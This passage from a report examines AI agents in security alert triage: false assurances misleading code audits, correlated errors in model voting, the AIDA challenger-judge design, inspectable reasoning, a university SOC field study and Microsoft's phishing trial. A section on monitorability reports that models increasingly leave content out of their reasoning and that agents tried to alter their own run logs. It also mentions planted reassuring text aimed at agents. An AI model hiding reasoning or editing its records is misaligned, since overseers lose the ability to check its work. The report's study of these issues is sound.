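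False assurances made several models miss more real flaws. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The largest drops were 19 percentage points, for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3. False warnings did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. The warnings pointed the model to the right place in the code, where it found the check that was supposedly missing.

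Showing the models every true note improved accuracy by only about two points in the two configurations where Liu and Gao tested this, and the gain could have been due to chance. On this task, the tool's wrong notes hurt the models much more than its true notes helped them.

The models' written answers suggest why the two kinds of false note had such different effects. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. A model has reason to look for something it is told is missing, but if told it is present, it has reason to move on, much as people stop checking an instrument that an automated aid has reported on. When Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the separate job of checking the notes, it refuted 76% of the claims in the false assurances and 79% of those in the false warnings, so it could usually refute a false assurance but often didn't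 try to during an audit.

Some of the gap may exist because false assurances are harder to refute, since showing that a check is absent means ruling out every place it could be. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted all the false warnings for 48 functions but all the false assurances for only 36.

Asking the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. On the first set of functions, rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 64% to 82%. When Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions, the gain shrank to seven percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Printing a false assurance right beside the line of code that contradicted it made no difference.

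Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, then audited the function in a second call with a list of the notes it had refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. With qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but neither change was significant. In earlier trials, listing the refuted notes as wrong had helped more than silently deleting them.

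The size of the effect varied between samples as well as between models. False assurances barely affected qwen-plus on the first set, where it flagged most functions as vulnerable regardless of the notes, but its score fell by 11 points on the later one. The audits covered short C and C++ functions in isolation, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off. Liu and Gao also wrote false notes that the code visibly contradicted. Real mistakes may be harder to refute, in which case the results would understate the problem.

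If the pattern carries over to triage, the main risk is missed attacks. The reasons for closing an alert are largely assurances, such as "the program is a known update" or "the employee is travelling", and a receiving agent seems least likely to check these findings. Attackers can also plant reassuring text in material that an agent reads.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Another common safeguard is to ask several agents and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each of three agents is wrong on 20% of alerts. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one agent. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, so running the extra agents costs more without reducing errors.

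Running the same model three times comes close to the second case. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on fact-checking, mathematics, code review and the truthfulness of answers. They estimated the correlation between the models' underlying judgements, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the same errors. For repeated runs of one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs gained almost nothing. This fits the ALERT-BENCH result, where a vote among three ReAct investigations missed slightly more attacks than a single investigation.

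*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that one possible fix, giving each run a different method, failed in competition mathematics. The instructions included starting from small cases and working backwards.

Using models from different companies helps more, but not enough to make their errors independent. Among open-weight models from different families, Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6. They also give a formula for the error rate that a majority approaches as the committee grows without limit, assuming that all its members are alike:

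error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate is 13.9%, so an unlimited number of such agents would do worse than three independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the same problem as a number of effective votes. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. If n voters have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 votes, and on this formula no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. (Kohli correlated the errors themselves, which gives lower figures than Li and Hai's method.)

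When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent votes would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, but people disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the errors are debatable. The exact figures are therefore uncertain for triage, where an alert either came from an attack or didn't.

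Other tests also found shared errors. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) notes that no method of choosing between models can succeed on a question they all get wrong. Such questions almost never occurred in its multiple-choice tests but did occur in open-ended mathematics and code. A triage verdict resembles multiple choice, with only two or three options, so some agent will usually have picked the right one, and the difficulty is knowing which agent to believe.

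When two agents agree, a reviewer can't tell from their agreement alone whether both are right or both are wrong. Suppose one agent accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. Both will accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and 5% if their errors overlap completely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models and found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors, but hardly changed how often they accepted the same false claim. Accuracy also mattered, and it varied a lot from pair to pair.

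Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. A SOC could do this with "the login session started the program" and "the login session did not start the program". The method misses shared errors when the models are consistently wrong, since they then accept the false statement and reject the true one.

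Disagreement is more informative, because two agents that give opposite verdicts can't both be right. A SOC could therefore close an alert only if every agent votes to close it. With three independent agents, each wrong on 20% of alerts, the SOC would miss 0.8% of attacks but escalate 48.8% of harmless alerts. If the agents made identical errors, it would miss 20% of attacks. Li and Hai found that choosing the voting rule based on how serious each kind of error is reduced their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50, and that allowing for correlated errors reduced it further to 50.77.

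These experiments gave every model the same material to judge. Agents in a SOC also often work from the same data, and if a log is missing a day, five different models searching it will all find nothing for that day. Adding a second source of evidence may therefore help more than adding a second model.

### A challenger and a judge

AIDA, the remedy that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* proposes, gives its agents different jobs instead of equal votes. They share a record that they can add to but not overwrite. For each alert, AIDA works as follows:

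1. A language model called the Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and notes whether it returned records, found nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a claim that the alert is an attack or harmless, citing the records that support it. If it has used all its searches, it must commit with the evidence it has.
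4. A second model, the Adversary, receives the claim and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the record and looks for contradictory or missing evidence. It cannot run searches of its own.
5. A third model, the Judge, weighs the claim and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or sends the Strategist back for something specific, up to a limit of three rounds.

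The Judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It can escalate on concrete evidence of malicious activity, but closing requires either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently thorough investigation. The Strategist's instructions also warn against treating an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless, an error that led to many of the missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH.

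In one example, an account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist judged this an attack with 95% confidence because the logins came too close together for a person. The Adversary objected that the record contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge agreed and closed the alert, and the logins were in fact harmless.

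AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%), while the five common designs, run on the same 1,247 alerts with the same model, each missed at least 40.4%. AIDA escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which 12 were harmless. If its miss and false-alarm rates held for 3,000 alerts a day, 1% of them attacks, it would escalate about 64 alerts a day, and roughly 35 of those would be false alarms. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with just under 2 cents for the simplest design.

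The comparison favours AIDA, because the researchers designed it after studying how the other designs failed on the same alerts. They adjusted its instructions using 170 separate alerts, but these came from the same four days of activity. In those instructions, they told the Strategist that the alert itself may contain the only evidence when an attacker is scanning or probing, which was the case in nearly all of the sample's attack alerts.

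A second scenario from the same collection of datasets is a fairer test. In it, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless alerts. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attacks, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 24%.

The researchers removed some parts of AIDA and reran it on 300 of the original alerts to find out which parts mattered. The counts below are calculated from the study's published rates. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes.

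| Version | Who decides | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the processing. The Judge made a measurable difference, mainly by preventing the false alarms that appeared when the Adversary made the final decision. The Adversary's contribution was too small to distinguish from chance.

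The full test of 1,247 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist would have closed, and it never requested another round of evidence. AIDA's low miss rate therefore probably comes more from the Strategist's investigation than from the debate that follows.

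AIDA's results also depend heavily on the underlying model. On the same 300 alerts, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's totals. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught 33 of the 54 attacks, and Llama 3.1 8B caught 5.

Separating the Strategist, Adversary and Judge roles doesn't make their errors independent, since all three run on the same model and read the same record. AIDA missed one attack in the second scenario. The Strategist had searched too narrowly, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted its conclusion. An Adversary that could run its own searches might have found the rest of the attack, but the researchers did not test one.

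## Showing the analyst how a conclusion was reached

Inspectable reasoning is a record of the evidence, searches and inferences behind an agent's verdict, detailed enough for an analyst to check the verdict without redoing the work. An analyst who doubts a verdict can also repeat the investigation, but that takes longer and loses the time the agent saved.

### What an inspectable verdict contains

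A verdict that an analyst can check includes the original log entries as well as the agent's description of them. It lists every search the agent ran, including those that failed or found nothing, and what the agent inferred from each entry. It also lists what the agent did not check and what finding would change the conclusion.

The table below applies this to the version of the late-night login where an intruder logs in and the agent mistakes the intruder's program for a software update.

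| | Bare verdict | Inspectable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Benign. The employee is travelling, and the new program is a routine update. | The same |
| Original records | None | Foreign login at 02:00. Program start at 02:04. Connection to an unfamiliar server at 02:05. Deployment record for an update with the same file name, for the finance department's laptops. |
| Searches | None | Server's address in a list of known bad addresses: no match. File name in the deployment records: one match. Other activity in the login session: search timed out. |
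| Inferences | None | The file names match, so the program is the update. The login came from abroad, so the employee is travelling. |
| Not checked | None | Whether this laptop was due to receive the update. Whether the login session started the program. |
| What would change the conclusion | None | Evidence that the laptop is outside the finance department, or that the employee is at home. |

The bare verdict gives the analyst nothing to check. The inspectable verdict is equally wrong but much easier to correct, because the analyst can see that the update was for the finance department and find out in a minute that this employee works in sales. The analyst can also see that the inference about travel is circular, since the login from abroad is the event the agent was supposed to explain.

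Many displays fall in between. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), one group of analysts saw the agent's decision on each email with a brief rationale and information about its accuracy. A brief rationale for the late-night login could mention the deployment record but omit the search that timed out.

Ordinary software can fill in much of an inspectable verdict. It can copy log entries and record each search as it runs, which prevents the model from rewording them. The inferences have to come from the model, and its list of what it didn't check will omit anything it failed to identify. For common alerts, a SOC could write a list of required checks in advance. When an unfamiliar program starts, for example, the checks should always include what started it and whether the machine was due to receive it. The software can then flag any check the agent skipped.

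### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives the most detailed account of analysts working with such a record. Two doctoral students joined a university's SOC as first-line analysts, worked regular shifts during about fourteen months of fieldwork, and built an agent around the procedures they learned. In the last four months, the researchers gave other analysts access, but only those whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced. All of them had worked there for at least six months. The study covers 108 tickets, the SOC's case files for alerts, that six analysts ran through the agent between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

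The agent gathered evidence and drafted a report, and the analyst filed the final version. The agent's tools were all read-only, so it could search logs and look up addresses but could not close a ticket, lock an account or make any other change. It mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single machine inside the SOC. The interface displayed and saved every reasoning step, tool call and raw result.

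At first, the agent reported its tools' findings as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating each lookup by hand. The researchers then added a browser that opened the web page behind each lookup and took a screenshot for the report. The model could only produce text, so analysts knew it had not made up the images. Of the final reports for the 105 tickets after this change, 78 kept every screenshot and 17 kept some. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the agent rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

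Only three tickets predate the screenshots, even though the agent had been available for more than four weeks. Using it was voluntary, and the distrust that led the researchers to add screenshots also kept early use low, so they had almost nothing to compare the later results against. The median similarity between the agent's draft and the final report was 50% before the change and 96.7% after it, but the 50% is the value for the middle ticket of three. The analysts were also getting used to the agent, and the researchers offered a new default prompt in July, so the screenshots may not explain all of the later growth.

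The analysts had good reason to trust a screenshot more than a written claim, but a screenshot only proves that a source returned a particular page. When the agent wrongly linked a malware sample to a Windows computer, the sample's page was genuine, so a screenshot would have confirmed the page's contents without showing that the link to the computer was wrong.

Analysts kept some or all of the agent's draft in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%). They kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%). In the other 34, they deleted the recommendation and filed the report with no action, usually leaving the rest of the draft nearly intact. The researchers conclude that analysts decide separately whether to keep an agent's evidence and whether to accept its judgement.

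This partly shows that analysts were thinking for themselves, but nearly all their changes went in one direction. The following counts, calculated from the study's published figures, show the pattern.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

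Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less severe. They changed none of the 38 benign verdicts, the kind that could hide a missed attack. All 38 may well have been right. If 1% of alerts are attacks, 38 alerts chosen at random have about a 68% chance of containing no attack, so careful and careless analysts would often both leave every benign verdict unchanged.

The study can't show how accurate the agent was. Nobody investigated the tickets independently, and the analysts reached their verdicts after using the agent, so their agreement doesn't confirm that it was right. The analysts also chose which alerts to give it and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. The researchers say that comparing verdicts doesn't measure accuracy, and suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets.

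Heavy reuse of the drafts also doesn't mean they were accurate. The median similarity between draft and final report rose from 69.8% with the original default prompt to 94.2% with the new one, which changed only the report's layout. It was 98.2% with prompts the analysts had written themselves. Those prompts could also tell the agent which lookups to make first and when to give up on a line of enquiry, so an analyst who habitually skips a check could end up with an agent that skips it too.

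The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, but they relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets take by hand. One analyst had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent.

The researchers found the results somewhat reassuring about overtrust, because analysts corrected the agent's verdicts and caught a web address it had invented. They add that the agent was not an official tool and that analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them more cautious. Official approval could make them less so. Towards the end, one analyst was already telling the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", meaning the agent.

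### When analysts delete the agent's doubts

On 26 of the 40 tickets where the agent was uncertain, the analyst deleted the uncertainty from the report and closed the ticket as benign. The analysts may have resolved the agent's doubts, or they may have deleted them without resolving them.

The evidence for the first reading is the 15 tunnel alerts, which make up more than half of these tickets. Analysts closed them because students at the university often set up tunnels. On this reading, the agent collected the evidence and a person supplied the local knowledge needed to judge it, as the researchers intended.

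But an analyst who knows that students often set up tunnels still doesn't know who set up this one. According to a sample alert in the study, attackers use the same service to control machines, and the SOC should confirm that the traffic is legitimate. Suppose one such tunnel in 200 belongs to an intruder. An analyst who closes 15 of these alerts without looking further has a 93% chance of being right about all of them, and will probably never find out if one was an attack. The study gives no comparable explanation for the other 11 tickets.

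The study's count of deletions doesn't show whether analysts had good reasons for them. A SOC could find out by asking analysts to replace each deleted doubt with whatever settled it. "Benign, because the device's owner confirmed the tunnel" and "benign, because students often do this" are both defensible reasons to close a ticket, but the second leaves more room for error. With only "benign" in the report, anyone who consults the ticket later will see a settled case.

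### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Showing an analyst the agent's reasoning may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, and Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think about the question reduced overreliance compared with simply showing them explanations. A plausible explanation gives the reader another reason to agree. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reviews this work and notes that explanations often make a system seem more reliable even when the explanations are incorrect.

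*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that the effect of explanations depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. In its account, people choose whether to engage with a task by weighing the effort against the benefit of getting it right. In five studies with 731 people, overreliance varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations could reduce overreliance, and the paper suggests that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking easy enough.

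The hypothetical SOC with 3,000 alerts a day shows how much the time needed to check a verdict matters. One in 892 of its benign verdicts was wrong. If checking a verdict takes ten minutes and always exposes an error, analysts will spend about 149 hours for each missed attack they find. If showing how the verdict was reached cuts the check to one minute, they will spend about 15 hours. An employer might gladly pay for either amount of time, but the analyst loses the ten minutes today and may never hear about a missed attack.

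A model's explanation doesn't necessarily make its conclusion easier to check, because the reader still has to find out whether the explanation is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared model-written explanations with passages from the original sources as aids for people checking factual claims. Its subtitle, "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong", gives the main reservation. If the model is mistaken, an explanation written to support its verdict will favour the wrong conclusion, but the mistake doesn't change what is in the log entries.

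The most relevant recent experiments tested agents that carry out tasks on the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve participants each. In the first, participants used an agent whose interface showed its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. They found the display long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that had large effects. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer.

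The second study tested three summaries of finished tasks. People found the most errors with a display of the task's requirements and how the agent had met them, fewer with a display built on citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. That is a serious problem for an agent in a SOC, because a reasonable step can still lead to a wrong conclusion, as it did when the agent investigated the late-night login by searching the deployment records for an unfamiliar program.

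In the third study, the researchers combined these lessons in a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, and none of the tasks involved security. In a SOC, an interface with these effects would speed up checking but make analysts more confident in the agent's work when they missed its errors.

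Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found it hard to help people review what was missing, such as information the agent had searched for but not found, or sources it had never opened. Empty searches and anything left unchecked probably need a prominent place in the verdict, because a busy analyst may never reach the end of a long record.

### The tool log and the model's own account

An agent leaves two kinds of record. Software writes the tool log, adding each search and its result as the agent works. The model writes everything else, including its plan, reasoning and final report. The two records can look alike on a screen, but the model can't misstate or omit entries in the tool log because it doesn't write them. In the first of the web studies, a participant read in the agent's trace that three items had gone into an online shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser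 held two.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared tool logs with agents' final reports in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made an average of 61 tool calls per session, and their reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. These figures were no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a sparse report did not indicate that a session would need it.

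The measure exaggerates the omissions somewhat, because it matches each claim in a report to at most one action. "I ran all the tests" counts as a single action even if it took ten commands. A summary also has to leave things out. More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports increasingly resembled the plan. An agent in a SOC might plan to find out what started a program, fail to get the log, move on, and then write a report that reads as though it had followed the plan.

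Another model can compare the report with the log, but it may accept claims that the log doesn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. They therefore drew no conclusions about how often the agents made false claims.

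Reading the model's step-by-step reasoning, often called its chain of thought, avoids the problem of selective reports only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the hint changes the answer and whether the written reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) was an early study of unfaithful reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews such work, reports that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Those models are now old, but the result shows that an explanation can read well and still omit something that affected the answer.

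A correct answer can also come with invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems in which software could verify each written step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and the gap between correct answers and valid steps widened as problems became harder than those in training. The experiment didn't measure faithfulness, and its models were far simpler than current agents. But it suggests that written steps may be least dependable on unfamiliar cases, where an analyst would most want to read them.

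Current models also need to write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models for monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

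*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the main results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

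In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning contained, and took this as good news for oversight. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it does write.

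AISI is mostly concerned with catching agents that do something they shouldn't, whereas an analyst is usually looking for an honest mistake. Neither can check a step that the model never wrote down. Linking a login to a program takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so a model could make the whole inference silently and then write a tidy justification.

An analyst can still use a justification that isn't faithful. If the agent writes that the program is an update because the file names match, the analyst can check that argument against the records, however the model actually reached its conclusion. An unfaithful account is more dangerous when something outside the evidence swayed the model. If an attacker planted a reassuring note in a file and the agent gave the deployment record as its reason, the analyst would check the deployment record and not the note. The tool log would at least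 show that the agent had opened the file.

The log is only useful as a check if the agent can't edit it. 凤凰网 reports that, according to OpenAI, agents running on GPT-6 Astra have tried to alter the records of their own runs, although they were open about it in their written reasoning. A SOC should therefore store the log on a system the agent can't write to.

### What a confidence score is worth

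Many agents attach a confidence score to their verdicts. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that verdicts given 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. In this invented example, a SOC has established the correct answers for 1,000 of its agent's verdicts.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
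| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 700 | 602 | 86% |

The agent is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. An analyst who trusts the 95% scores will expect 35 mistakes among those 700 verdicts, but there are 98. The SOC can correct the display by showing 86% instead of 95%. This makes the score accurate but doesn't help the analyst find the 98 mistakes, because all 700 verdicts still have the same score. The correction may also stop working when the model or the mix of alerts changes.

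Longer reasoning can make overconfidence worse. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked models that process images and text to reason about a question and answer it several times, with their earlier attempts in view. After a single round, the models assigned almost 100% probability to their answers, though their accuracy had not improved. The paper measured probabilities inside the model, which can differ from a percentage the model writes in a report. But an agent that rereads its draft before scoring it is in a similar position, and its score may partly reflect how often it has already stated the conclusion.

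A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are attacks, and an agent labels every alert "benign, 95% confident". It is right 950 times, as its score implies, but it misses all 50 attacks. To be useful, the score has to be lower for attacks than for harmless alerts.

The analyst also needs to know how much confidence justifies closing an alert, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as escalating a harmless alert, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. A calibrated verdict of "benign, 95% confident" leaves a 5% chance of an attack, so the analyst should escalate the alert, although most people would probably read that score as permission to close it. A display could prevent this misunderstanding by showing the chance of an attack next to the threshold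 for closing. Little is known about whether this would change what analysts do. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals affect decisions to escalate, particularly when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

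## Reviewing the agent's verdicts

The best evidence on how analysts respond to an agent's verdicts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, which sells an agent that triages phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware). Analysts in the trial were much more likely to miss an attack when the agent had called it harmless. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so it is debatable whether relying on the agent was a mistake.

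### Microsoft's phishing trial

James Bono of Microsoft describes the trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts from outside the company each judged 25 emails as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts examined the whole set and found that 11 were malicious and 82 were harmless.

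Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The 52 in the control group saw their emails in random order, with no help from the agent. The 56 in the informed group saw the agent's verdict on every email and could open a brief rationale. The emails that the agent had judged malicious came first, and analysts knew that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The 59 in the blind group also saw the emails judged malicious first but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

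The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would respond. To create a missed attack, Bono took a malicious email, changed the verdict to "not malicious", and attached the agent's rationale for a similar harmless email. A fake message from Microsoft 365, for example, could carry the rationale for a real one. To create a false alarm, Bono changed a harmless email's verdict to "malicious" and attached the rationale for a similar malicious email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one missed attack and one false alarm. The agent's verdicts on the other 23 emails, four malicious and 19 harmless, were correct.

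| Email | Agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Informed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Malicious (right) | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |

The agent's "not malicious" verdicts strongly influenced analysts whether they were right or wrong, but its "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the malicious verdicts without checking them, noting that the informed group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Similarly, the language models that audited source code disputed false warnings far more often than false assurances.

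These percentages come from small samples. Each analyst saw only one planted missed attack, so about 26 of 56 informed analysts missed theirs, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. A rough calculation puts the true difference between 12 and 46 percentage points. For planted false alarms, the agent could plausibly have done anything from reducing errors by 13 points to increasing them by 25. The trial therefore shows clearly that a false "not malicious" verdict misleads analysts, but it does not rule out that a false "malicious" verdict does too.

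The order of the emails may also have contributed. Informed analysts always saw the planted missed attack among the last 20 emails, nearly all of which were harmless, and may have stopped expecting attacks by then. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rate on these emails would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

### The gains in speed and accuracy

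Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and that analysts review only the rest. Nobody in the trial worked this way, so Bono combined the informed group's performance on the emails marked malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the others. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Bono repeated the calculation for an agent that catches 80% of attacks and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts.

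| | Analysts alone | With a perfect agent | With an 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Malicious judgements that were right | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Attacks found per minute, relative to analysts alone | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Bono's other headline figure, a 77% improvement in accuracy, refers to the F1 score, which combines the first two rows of the table. That score rose from 0.53 to 0.93 with the perfect agent and to 0.77 with the 80% agent. If one email in five was malicious, instead of about one in eight, speed increased 3.1-fold with the 80% agent.

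According to Bono, these gains do not reduce protection, but the evidence for this is weak because the 80% agent closes a fifth of the attacks before any analyst sees them. With that agent, the share of attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%, though the difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting for analysts' experience and was not statistically significant.

Depending on the assumptions, 78 to 87% of the gain in speed came from skipping the emails marked harmless, and the rest came from the verdicts and rationales.

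Microsoft already sells the agent on this basis. When it announced the general release, Microsoft wrote that the agent resolves false positives, escalates only malicious cases, and had "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". It left out that the trial measured attacks found per minute of analysts' time. A successor, Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, does the same for identity and cloud alerts. The trial tested only email, where most of the evidence fits in one folder. An identity alert concerns a suspicious login, like the one at two in the morning, and may take several searches to resolve.

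The trial was a vendor's study of its own product, used only 11 malicious emails, and lasted a single session. Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, though this did not change the overall pattern. The analysts had not used the agent before, and months of correct verdicts might make them trust it more.

### A bias or a sensible saving of effort

In each set of 25 emails, the agent marked 20 as harmless, but one was an attack. On average, informed analysts missed 0.46 attacks among these 20, and the control group missed 0.17, a difference of 0.29. But the informed group raised fewer false alarms, 2.7 (19 × 0.14) compared with 6.7 (19 × 0.35) for the control group. Seeing the verdicts therefore prevented about four false alarms per set, or roughly 14 for every extra missed attack.

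Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The table below, calculated from the trial's error rates, compares three ways of handling the 20 emails. It gives each false alarm a weight of 1 and leaves out the time spent reviewing.

| Approach | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 4 times as bad | 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
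|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict without review | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Review with the verdict visible | 0.46 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 48.7 |
| Review without seeing the verdict | 0.17 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 23.7 |

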